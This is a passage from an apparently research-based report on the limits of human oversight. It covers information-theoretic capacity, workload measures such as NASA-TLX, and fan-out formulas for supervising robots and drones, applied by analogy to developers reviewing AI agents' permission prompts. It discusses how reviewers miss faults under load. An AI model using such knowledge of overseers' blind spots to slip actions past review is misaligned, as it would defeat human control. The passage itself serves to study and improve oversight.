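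Running more trials would not show what the figure means. To identify a tone as "number 9", a listener has to hear it and also remember what number 9 sounded like. Critics have therefore argued that the limit of six or seven categories comes from memory for the labels, not from any channel between ear and response. This seems plausible, since people can tell apart far more pitches when they hear two tones side by side. Anyone who repeats Pollack's experiment should get a figure close to his 2.5 bits, but the table of answers cannot show that a channel capacity explains it.

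### Capacity as a trade-off

Some researchers think the critics rejected too much. In *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, Christie, Johnson and Schrater (2023) accept that long codes are unrealistic for a brain but show that Hick's logarithm can arise without them. In their simulation, each message makes one neuron fire faster than the rest, amid random background firing. A decoder uses the firing to keep updating the probability of each message, and responds once its uncertainty falls to half a bit.

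The decoder's time to answer rose with the logarithm of the number of possible messages, even though each message was sent alone. The decoder also got faster as it learned which messages were common, much as people get faster with practice. A stricter threshold made it slower but more accurate.

This answers Laming's objection about single signals, at least in principle, though Christie and colleagues describe the simulation as a toy model. But it does not imply a fixed capacity, because the decoder's time depends on the strength of the signal, its prior expectations and the certainty required. Even within a single message, the decoder gains information quickly at first and then more slowly.

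Other recent work starts from a part of Shannon's theory that the psychologists of the 1950s mostly left alone. Rate-distortion theory asks how little information is enough if some errors are acceptable. One first assigns a cost, called the distortion, to each possible mistake. The answer is then a curve instead of a single capacity:

R(D) = min I(X; Y)

where the minimum runs over all ways of responding whose average distortion is at most D. For a reviewer who sees as many bad actions as good ones, with every mistake counting equally, an error rate of 10% requires at least 0.53 bits per action and an error rate of 1% requires 0.92.

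The choice of distortion measure can change how many bits a reviewer needs. If one action in a hundred is bad and a 1% error rate is acceptable, the reviewer needs zero bits, because approving everything meets that standard. If the reviewer must catch 90% of the bad actions and stop no more than 1% of the harmless ones, the minimum is about 0.05 bits per action.

Rational inattention, an approach that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, puts a price on information. People choose how closely to look so as to minimise

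average cost of errors + λ × I(X; Y)

where λ is the price of one bit of attention. Suppose that wrongly stopping a harmless command costs 1 unit, approving a bad one costs 10, and a bit costs about 2.1. If 5% of commands are bad, the best policy uses about 0.09 bits per command, catches 82% of the bad commands and stops 11% of the harmless ones. If only 1% are bad, the best policy is to approve everything without looking. The reviewer in this example has the same abilities throughout, but supplies some information in one job and none in the other.

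Psychologists such as Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman apply a similar idea to actions. They define policy complexity as the mutual information between the situations a person encounters and the actions the person takes. It is high for someone who responds to every situation differently and zero for someone who always does the same thing. When complexity is penalized, the best policy is biased towards whatever action the person takes most often, which is one possible explanation of habits.

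These models address several of the earlier objections. A distortion measure can penalize a large error more than a near miss, so it can represent the order of Luce's tones, and it can penalize a deleted database more than a typing error. It also handles the reviewer who approves every bad action and stops every good one. That reviewer has perfect mutual information but the highest possible distortion.

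They deal less well with others. The information term still treats the possibilities as interchangeable, even when the distortion does not. In its simplest form, rational inattention implies that telling apart two nearly identical things takes no more information than telling apart two very different ones, if the probabilities and stakes are the same. To address this, the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed replacing the Shannon cost with one under which similar possibilities are harder to distinguish. R(D) is also only a lower limit on the information a task requires. A real reviewer may need more, because getting close to that limit may take the same long codes that Laming considered unrealistic.

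The models also require someone to list the possible situations, their probabilities and how bad each mistake would be. An experimenter can do this for ten tones, but for an agent's commands all three are largely guesswork. Researchers also have to infer λ from how people behave in a given task, and it may change with practice, fatigue or the way a screen presents the information. Anyone who wanted to use a value of λ from an experiment with lamps for permission prompts would have to check it again first. They still could not divide C by R to get a number of agents, because these models contain no C that stays the same across tasks.

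## Can mental workload be measured, and is there a point of overload?

Psychologists who no longer believed in a fixed channel capacity still needed to answer practical questions, such as whether a new cockpit would give a pilot too much to do. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers who studied how people work with machines tried to answer these questions by measuring mental workload. If they could measure what share of a person's mental resources a task used, overload would be the point where that share reached 100%.

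### From one channel to several resources

*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) describes early theories in which a person has a single channel and neglects one task while the channel is busy with another. These theories don't easily explain how people do two things at once. In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that attention is more like a budget that a person can divide among several tasks, and that performance suffers when the tasks together need more than the budget contains.

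But some pairs of tasks interfere with each other more than others. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. Christopher Wickens explained this with multiple resource theory, which replaces the single budget with several. In his theory, tasks interfere most when they draw on the same budget. Seeing and hearing use different resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and making a response. Within vision, Wickens also separated recognising objects from noticing movement at the edge of view.

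By this theory, a developer who reads commands from two AI agents would find it hard to follow both, because reading each stream uses the same visual and verbal resources. Having a computer read one stream aloud would reduce the visual load, but the developer would still have to think about both in words.

Effort also helps with some tasks more than others. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Army, describes a distinction that Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow drew in 1975. Trying harder improves performance on a resource-limited task, such as holding nine digits in memory, but hardly helps on a data-limited task, such as reading a small, blurry letter on an eye chart, because the information isn't there. Many tasks are a mixture, in which more effort improves performance until the person has used all the available information.

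The distinction matters for oversight. If a permission prompt shows a script's name but not its contents, the developer can't tell whether the script deletes a database, however carefully they read the prompt. They may miss the fault with most of their mental resources unused. Giving them fewer prompts wouldn't help, but showing them the script might.

### Asking people to rate their workload

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people about it after a task. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland developed with pilots in mind and published in 1988. Babaei and colleagues found 270 papers published at a leading conference on human–computer interaction from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, and all but two used NASA-TLX.

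A person rates the task on six scales, each a line with 21 marks that give scores from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. In the original version, they also compare all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) explains this step with the example that time pressure may mean little in a task without a deadline. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chooses it, and the weights add up to 15.

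Here is how a developer might score an hour of answering permission prompts, with invented numbers:

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, looking and remembering the task required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
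| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform that well | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The products add up to 890, so the weighted score is 890 ÷ 15 ≈ 59. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which gives 270 ÷ 6 = 45. Both scores describe the same experience, but the plain average counts the very low physical rating as much as the others.

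Hart and Staveland introduced the weights to reduce the large differences between people's scores. According to Babaei and colleagues, later analysis by Nygren found that averaging several ratings had produced the improvement and the weights added little, and the unweighted version is now the recommended one. The choice makes less difference in some real data than in the developer's example. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings by 20 pilots from 716 simulated missions and found an average of 43.2 without weights and 47.0 with them. (The pilots set their weights by a different method from the 15 pairs.)

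The performance scale is awkward for oversight because overseers often don't know what they have missed, and an undetected mistake makes the workload look lower. If the developer later learned that they had approved a disastrous command, they might change their performance rating from 30 to 90, which would raise the weighted score by 8 points.

With other questionnaires, people rate their workload during the task or estimate their capacity directly. Air traffic controllers using the Instantaneous Self-Assessment rate their workload from 1 to 5 when a light flashes every two minutes. This catches short peaks that a single rating at the end may blur, but it briefly interrupts the task. With the Malvern Capacity Estimate, controllers estimate how much more or less traffic they could have handled, on a scale from −100% to +100%. This is close to asking how many agents one person can supervise,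 but it relies on the controller's own judgment, and someone who doesn't realize they are missing faults may well overestimate their capacity.

### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

Researchers can also estimate workload without self-reports by giving people a second task. In the more common design, the person prioritizes the main task and does the second with whatever capacity is left. The researchers measure performance on each task alone, then on both together.

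A developer could, for example, review commands while saying "yes" whenever a tone sounds. Suppose they respond to 98% of the tones when doing nothing else, 90% while reviewing routine commands and 60% while reviewing changes to a live database. Even if they reviewed both kinds of command equally accurately, the lower response rate would indicate that the database changes left them less spare capacity.

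Researchers can also reverse the design. The person prioritizes the second task, and researchers measure how much performance on the main task drops. This can imitate a busy workplace, where an overseer has to answer colleagues as well as review commands.

A second task measures only the resources that it uses. Listening to tones and answering aloud may not require a developer's eyes, so doing it well doesn't prove that the developer could read another agent's output. Vogl and colleagues recommend choosing the second task with Wickens's resources in mind, and say that no single one works for every main task. The second task can also interfere with the main one, which would be dangerous in real traffic. A less artificial option is to use a task that is already part of the job, such as a pilot's radio calls.

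### Heart rate, pupils and other bodily signals

Researchers can record bodily signals continuously without asking the person to do anything extra. When workload rises, the heart tends to beat faster and at more regular intervals, breathing speeds up, the pupils widen, and people blink less. Electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in the brain's electrical rhythms, and a light sensor on the forehead can track how much oxygen the blood carries to the front of the brain.

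Some of these signals follow task demands fairly well. Vogl and colleagues cite a combat flight simulator study in which pilots' heart rates changed most during a tactical manoeuvre designed to be the hardest phase. They also cite a meta-analysis by Hughes and colleagues, which found that heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, works best as a measure of workload in long tasks. Blood pressure barely responded to workload.

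These signals also respond to things other than workload. Fear and poor fitness can affect heart rate, humid air affects the skin's electrical conductivity, and pupils react to light. The Army laboratory where Vogl and colleagues work found eye-tracking data from its helicopter simulator hard to interpret, partly because night and snow changed the light in the cockpit. High workload weakens the brain's alpha rhythm and fatigue strengthens it, so the effects could cancel out in someone who is both overloaded and tired.

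A fast heartbeat may indicate that an overseer is under strain, but it can't tell us whether they are looking at the right command.

### When the measures disagree

Ratings, performance and bodily signals often don't rise and fall together, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews pointed out that each of the three can indicate higher workload, lower workload or no change, which makes 27 possible combinations. All three change in the same direction in only two of these.

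Some disagreements between workload measures are easy to explain. When a task becomes harder, people may keep up their performance by trying harder, which raises their workload ratings and heart rate. Vogl and colleagues give a much more puzzling example, in which someone's performance stays steady and their bodily activity falls, but they report a higher workload.

For oversight, the most worrying combination is poor performance when every other measure looks fine. A developer who approves commands at a glance could feel relaxed, have a steady heart rate, answer every tone and still miss nearly every dangerous command.

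Babaei and colleagues tested how well questionnaires detect a change in difficulty. In their online experiment, 98 people typed sentences with one key, pressing it when the right group of letters lit up. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People needed 5.6 highlight steps to type each character in the easy version and 11.8 in the hard one. Yet their average scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second questionnaire, which covered separate mental resources, did not detect the change either.

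This is weaker evidence against the questionnaires than it appears. The highlight moved twice as fast in the hard version, so 11.8 steps took about 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for the easy version. People therefore typed at almost the same speed in both, and it isn't obvious that the hard version should have felt much harder. Babaei and colleagues also acknowledge that each participant tried only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

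More troubling, the two questionnaires had a correlation of only 0.23 with each other. NASA-TLX scores were also only weakly correlated with typing speed, at −0.23. Results like these have led some researchers to doubt that mental workload is a single thing inside a person that different instruments measure more or less well. They treat it as a convenient summary of whatever a particular instrument records. On this view, a NASA-TLX score would be meaningful only in comparison with other NASA-TLX scores, and turning it into a percentage of used capacity would make no sense.

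The popularity of NASA-TLX doesn't establish that it measures mental workload. Joost de Winter argued in 2014 that the questionnaire may have become the standard because NASA's name gave it an early audience, and researchers then chose it because others had. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) entry gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice for developing such scales.

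### What counts as a high score?

In *How High is High?*, Grier (2015) collected 1,173 NASA-TLX scores from 237 papers to help put such scores in context. According to Babaei and colleagues, they ranged from 6.21 to 88.5 and depended on the type of task, the person's expertise and sources of stress. In two of the samples, people did nothing but wait, and their average scores were still above zero (12.0 and 14.8), perhaps because waiting can be frustrating.

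A later review by Morten Hertzum covered 556 papers and found an average score of 42, though scores varied with the field, the technology, the region and whether the study took place in a laboratory. The fighter pilots' unweighted average of 43.2 was almost the same. The people typing with one key rated their task at about 50, higher than the pilots rated simulated air combat, probably because people judge a task against what they are used to. The pilots were combat-ready and averaged nearly 550 hours on that aircraft, whereas the typists were using an unfamiliar and very slow keyboard.

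The distances between scores are also uncertain. Estes found that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a step on one part of the scale can reflect a larger change in workload than the same step elsewhere. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* raises the more basic question of whether it makes sense to add or average the six ratings.

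Even so, some researchers cite thresholds. A study of nine physicians in *Sample records for workload assessment task* associates scores of about 50 or more with reduced performance in other industries. This threshold may be a useful warning in an industry where someone has checked it, but it seems doubtful as a general limit because it would put the typists on the edge of overload and most of the pilots' missions safely below it.

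### The search for a red line

Sandra Hart hoped that researchers would find a "red line", the point where high workload becomes too high. According to the research firm MeasuringU, nobody has collected the data needed to set one for NASA-TLX.

The idea of a point of overload is reasonable. In 1976 David Meister described how performance changes with demand, and Dick de Waard later extended his model. As demand rises from a moderate level, performance at first stays high without much extra effort. Then the person can keep it high only by working harder. Eventually they can't work any harder and performance falls, until at very high demand they fail or give up. Researchers usually put the point of overload, or "red line", where performance starts to fall.

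The best evidence for a red line is therefore a drop in performance on a particular task as demand increases. Herbert Colle and Gary Reid, for example, estimated one using a simulated air-to-ground combat mission. But finding the line this way means pushing people past it. Ratings or bodily signals are useful mainly because they might give a warning before that happens. An overseer's performance is also harder to monitor than a pilot's, because a missed fault may not be discovered until much later, if at all.

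A red line found in one setting may not apply in another, because what a person can handle depends on their experience, their fatigue and the standard they are trying to meet. Vogl and colleagues compare a student who wants 100% on an exam with one who is content with 75%. The first student faces a higher demand from the same exam. Similarly, an overseer faces a higher demand when they must catch a larger share of faults.

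Workload also depends on strategy. A developer who spends less time on each command, as the controllers did with aircraft, may stay below any red line while the hit rate falls. People who realise they are doing badly tend to report a higher workload, so a high rating doesn't prove that overload caused the failure.

Howard and colleagues, cited by Babaei and colleagues, found that people respond differently to an additional task than to the same task becoming harder. Giving a developer a second agent may therefore affect them differently from giving them one agent with more difficult commands, even if both raise the workload score by 10 points.

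In multiple resource theory, each resource can have its own point of overload. A driver who types a message may overload vision and the hands while barely using hearing and speech. An overall workload score would average the demands on all four and could look acceptable. Making a hands-free call instead spreads the demand across more of these resources, which may reduce the overload without reducing the total work.

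Some designers avoid rating workload by limiting how much of a shift an operator can be busy, for example to 70%.

### Too little work

Reducing demand too far can make performance worse. De Waard's version of the model includes a region of underload, where people have so little to do that they disengage. Performance in this model is best at moderate demand.

Researchers often trace this pattern to an experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908, in which mice learned a habit better with medium electric shocks than with weak or strong ones. Learning under shocks is very different from watching a screen. Later psychologists extended the idea to human performance.

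Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. Suppose a task needs 30 units of attention. Someone with a capacity of 100 units would use 30% of it, but if boredom had reduced their capacity to 40 units, the same task would use 75%. A sudden problem that needed 60 units would then overload them, although they could have handled it when they were busier.

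If this is right, someone with almost nothing to do could report a high workload. The people in Grier's data who only waited reported low workloads, which doesn't fit very well, though waiting isn't the same as watching for a fault. Vogl and colleagues say researchers still don't know where to set the red line for underload.

This complicates the question of how many agents one person can supervise, because the smallest number is not necessarily the safest. A developer watching one quiet agent, for example, might do better with two.

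### Comparing workloads instead of setting a limit

Hart and Staveland acknowledged the disagreement about what workload is, but argued that it matters in practice and can be measured. NASA-TLX did well on some of Babaei and colleagues' tests. Its six ratings were reasonably consistent with one another, and people who had just done a harder memory exercise didn't rate the typing task differently. Mansikka and Virtanen cite earlier research in which fighter pilots' ratings in simulators were as sensitive as bodily measures.

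The questionnaire is most useful when the same people compare two situations. In *Effects of mental workload on physiological and subjective responses during traffic density monitoring*, Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016) used NASA-TLX along with heart and muscle signals to study 16 operators in a city traffic control centre. They found that the operators had a higher workload in dense traffic than in light traffic. This comparison is useful even if nobody knows what score would be too high, because each person's habits in using the scale affect both ratings.

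Such a comparison works only if the form stays the same. Jan Noyes and Daniel Bruneau found that people reported a higher workload for the same task when they filled in the form on a computer rather than on paper, and *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in the scale's design and in how researchers round the ratings may bias results. Dropping a scale also changes the score, although it may not change the ranking much. Mansikka and Virtanen found that leaving out physical demand left the pilots' missions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. A close match was likely because they compared the full score with an average of five of its six ratings. The match doesn't show whether either score measures workload well.

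Disagreement between measures over time in the same person can also be informative. If ratings and heart rate rise while performance stays the same, the person may be using up their reserve of effort. A supervisor could then reduce the demand before performance falls, without knowing exactly where the red line is.

A company could use the same approach to choose between two layouts for permission prompts. Suppose the same developers review similar commands with both, catch 60% of the planted faults each time, and give average NASA-TLX scores of 55 for the old layout and 40 for the new one. The new layout provides the same protection for less effort. If they caught only 40% of the faults with the new layout, the lower score might just mean they were checking less. Even if they caught 60% with both, the company couldn't work out from the 15-point difference how many more prompts a developer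 could take on. To find out, it would have to add prompts and see when the hit rate fell.

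## How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have approached this question by timing the work instead of rating how hard it feels. They measure how long a robot can run without help and how long a person needs to help it, then use those times to calculate fan-out, the number of machines one person can operate or supervise at an acceptable standard. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, still describes fan-out as the way researchers estimate how many drones one person can control.

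### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derived the formula and explained it with a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Someone first has to choose the lowest acceptable performance, such as a minimum speed towards the target. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave the robot alone before its performance falls below that threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

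One cycle of neglect and interaction lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the person's time. A single robot therefore uses this share of the person's attention:

IT / (NT + IT)

If every robot uses the same share, the number that fits into all of the person's time is one divided by that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run for 300 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 60 seconds. The fan-out is 300/60 + 1 = 6. The operator spends 60 seconds on each of the six robots and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again. A car's neglect time is close to zero because the driver has to keep steering, so its fan-out is close to 1.

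A higher fan-out doesn't always mean a better system. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next tree, but it also gets less done. They also imagine a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator ends up with less free time.

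### Why neglect time is hard to measure

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they made progress. These times were consistently longer than the neglect times they saw when people used the robots. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and often set short goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems alone.

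Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another. Their version of fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time.

Interaction time was also a problem, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood split it into checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. The first two parts probably take longer when there are more robots, so using the interaction time measured with one robot can make the fan-out estimate too high. If the delivery operator needs 60 seconds per robot when supervising one but 90 seconds when supervising six, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3.

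They couldn't time these thoughts directly, so they estimated their length by dividing activity time by the fan-out they observed. This is a reasonable way to compare two control screens, but it can't confirm the formula, because they used the formula to get the estimate.

A more direct method is to keep adding robots until the team's output stops rising. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users reached this plateau at about eight robots in a simulated search. Finding a plateau takes many trials at each number of robots, and the plateau may reflect the task rather than the operator's limit. If there are only two targets to find, a third robot won't help even if the operator has time to supervise it.

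*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) returned to the problem of trust by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. In its study, the two most common fan-out models both predicted more robots than people could handle. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many a person can supervise, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the person's estimate of the robot's ability gets less accurate.

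The delivery robots show how errors in either direction can cause this. An operator who checks each robot after 120 seconds, although it could run for 300, has time for only three. If an operator with six robots leaves each one for 600 seconds, each robot spends 300 of every 660 seconds stopped, so on average only a little over three are running or getting help.

A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), found the new model more accurate in a second test setting as well. This supports the claim that the older formulas are too optimistic, although both tests come from the same line of research.

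### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

The original formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT) to account for this. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their version is:

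FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each delivery robot waits 20 seconds in a queue and spends 70 seconds in trouble before anyone notices, the fan-out is 300/(60 + 20 + 70) + 1 = 3. The extra 90 seconds halve the number of robots one person can supervise.

The revised formula counts waiting as operator time, although waiting doesn't occupy the operator. Each robot's cycle now lasts 450 seconds but needs only 60 seconds of attention, so three robots keep the operator busy for 40% of the time. The operator might be able to help a fourth, though more robots would probably sit idle. Waiting times also change with the number of robots, so a figure measured with four may not apply to eight. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as a more conservative upper limit, and don't claim it predicts exactly how many vehicles someone can control.

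They tested the idea with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

- a text table of the schedule
- a coloured timeline of the same information
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes
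- a timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for dealing with a problem once the operator had selected the drone. They made up 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. The people who received suggestions did badly because they focused too much on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

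These percentages are rough, because with only three people at each level, one unusual participant could change a result considerably. Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. None of the participants had operated real drones. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the percentages describe a change in the formula's output, not a limit that anyone reached by adding drones.

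Their measure of unnoticed problems was also indirect: they counted the time when a drone needed help and the operator wasn't doing any other task. An operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it could therefore count as not having noticed. Even so, the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is large enough to suggest that operators had more trouble noticing problems than finding time to fix them.

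### The 70% rule

Utilisation is the share of working time an operator is busy with tasks. The original fan-out formula assumes 100% utilisation, which leaves no spare time for unexpected events. Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier studies for the claim that performance becomes significantly worse when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. One is a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain with controllers of Tomahawk cruise missiles.

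Queueing theory helps explain why performance might suffer well before 100%. Suppose problems arise at random and take 60 seconds to fix on average, with a lot of variation. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the operator starts on a problem is:

60 seconds × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

When an operator is busy half the time, problems wait 60 seconds on average. At 70% the average wait is 140 seconds, and at 90% it is 540 seconds. The wait doesn't jump suddenly at 70%, so the best limit depends on how long a problem can safely wait. An operator of slow warehouse robots could probably work above 70%, while someone supervising aircraft might need to stay well below it.

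The rule allows four delivery robots in the example without waiting times, because four keep the operator busy 67% of the time and five would raise that to 83%. This is a sensible correction to the original answer of six.

But the rule can't prevent the delays that mattered most in the drone experiment, which occurred when operators had no other task. Utilisation is also hard to measure for someone whose job is mainly to watch. Cummings and Mitchell include perception and thinking in their definition, but a computer log mostly records clicks. A developer who spends ten minutes reading an agent's changes and then clicks once could look almost idle.

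### Watching automated vehicles

Many fan-out studies combine watching machines with fixing them, so a low fan-out may only mean that fixing takes a long time. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) studied watching on its own. At Coventry University, 24 people watched videos from three, five, seven or nine simulated self-driving vehicles for 15 minutes at a time. When a vehicle seemed to need help, they assigned it to an imaginary remote driver and went back to watching.

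Participants were most aware of what was happening when they supervised five vehicles, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. With only three, people tended to micromanage and called for help when a vehicle didn't need it. This is some evidence that giving a supervisor too few machines can also cause mistakes.

The results for nine vehicles are less clear. Bogg and Birrell concluded that people could handle temporary surges to nine without performing significantly worse, but Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes a considerable drop in performance. Both may be right, because a drop can look large in a group of 24 without being statistically significant. Neither supports nine as a safe number for a whole shift.

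*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes in more detail the events people were looking for. Every event began with a vehicle stopping. A timer showed how long it had been stationary, a coloured border usually changed after ten seconds, and a text message gave a reason for the stop. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle presented a situation designed to prompt a call for help, so a person watching five vehicles would see seven or eight of these situations in a session.

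People relied heavily on the messages. They helped 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Leaving it alone was often correct, so the 94% isn't a rate of missed faults. But this reliance suggests that the limit of five to seven depends on vehicles sending useful reports about themselves. The limit may not hold for problems a vehicle doesn't report, such as driving smoothly towards the wrong destination.

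### One commander and more than 100 robots

A much larger number comes from a US military research programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from a 2021 exercise at an army training site, where commanders wearing virtual-reality headsets sent drones and ground robots to search a mock town.

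The team estimated each commander's workload every five seconds. About 3% of the 12,181 estimates exceeded the overload threshold, and the longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

The most stressful shift was a demonstration for visitors. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. After the visitors left, about 95% were normal, though one overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. The commander started with 91 physical robots and deployed 74 of them while the visitors were watching. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. For the exercise's largest launch, with 140 physical robots in place, two commanders divided the town between them.

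The longest overload happened the next day, when the commander was trying to get 30 simulated robots working after repeated network failures. Managing a small number of unresponsive robots was evidently harder than managing a large number of responsive ones.

The workload estimates are uncertain. Sensors measured heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, but the headset couldn't track eye movements, so the team used an average from a model of one person supervising one drone for visual workload. That average may be too low, because visual demand is probably the part of the job that changes most with a hundred robots. The estimates of physical workload may be too high, because stress seems to have raised them.

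Both commanders were developers of the system and had worked on the project for about four years. They also had help from safety spotters, who watched the robots in the field, and from other team members, who changed batteries and passed on messages. A company that hired one newly trained commander and removed everyone else might not get the same results.

Adams and colleagues show that an expert commanding a swarm of about this size can complete missions. Their workload figures don't measure what share of failing robots the commander noticed. One commander recalled issuing orders when position reports were at least half a minute late, and called it flying blind.

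### Why the published answers differ so much

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed earlier experiments in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* and doubted that their numbers could be meaningfully compared, because the studies used different levels of automation and defined control differently. The table includes several results from that review, along with an estimate from an operator in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), who thought four robots would be the limit for a half-hour search-and-rescue mission.

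| Machines | Number per person | What the person did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | 1, or 2 with reliable automation | Handled both the route and the camera | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
| Search-and-rescue robots | 4 | Assigned areas to different robots | *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* |
| Combat drones | 5 | Changed plans and managed attacks | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
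| Self-driving vehicles | 5–7 | Watched and passed on problems | *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* |
| Simulated search robots | About 8 | Set goals for each robot | *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* |
| Search munitions | Up to 8 | Set high-level goals | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
| Cruise missiles | Up to 12 | Managed missiles that flew themselves | Cummings, Bruni and colleagues |
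| Mixed swarm, partly simulated | About 100 | Gave orders to groups | Adams and colleagues |

The vehicles' autonomy explains much of the range up to 12. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues distinguish between keeping a vehicle stable, choosing its route and managing its mission. Someone who has to keep a drone stable has little attention left for anything else. The missile controllers managed only the mission, so each missile had a long neglect time.

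However, more autonomy doesn't guarantee better supervision. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlling up to four drones did better when they approved each automated decision than when the system acted unless they vetoed it. But in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, predicted capacity fell least in the version with a veto. Requiring approval gives people more decisions to make, while relying on a veto makes it easier to let a bad decision through. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto its decisions, and it shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

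One person can supervise about a hundred machines, rather than about ten, by giving orders to groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but that one command to many robots reduces the interaction time for each. In Oregon State University's announcement of the study, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments; the commander doesn't drive each vehicle.

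If the delivery operator could give a 60-second command to ten robots at once, the same formula would allow six groups, or 60 robots. This works only while each group behaves like one machine. Suppose each robot also needs a minute of individual help every 50 minutes. Ten robots then add ten minutes of work in every 50, so a group takes up 37% of the operator's time instead of 17%. The operator can then supervise only two full groups, or 20 robots.

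The swarm commanders had the same difficulty. They could usually let the software choose which robots to send, but sometimes they had to select robots one by one, and one commander felt "red lined" when this happened. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found a related tradeoff in experiments. Group commands let one person manage more agents but made it harder to observe and direct any particular one.

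The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on the standard of success. A looser standard lengthens neglect time and raises fan-out, even if the machine and the person stay the same. If a delivery robot can go 600 seconds without help because lateness doesn't matter, fan-out rises from 6 to 11. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) includes the cost of the mission for a similar reason. If an extra drone finds more targets but makes losing a drone more likely, whether it is worth adding may depend on the mission.

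Some standards for how many machines one person can supervise, such as how many of them are busy, don't capture the most important errors. In an experiment that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, operators got used to accepting combat drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and attacks on things that weren't targets increased.

### What would have to be true of AI agents

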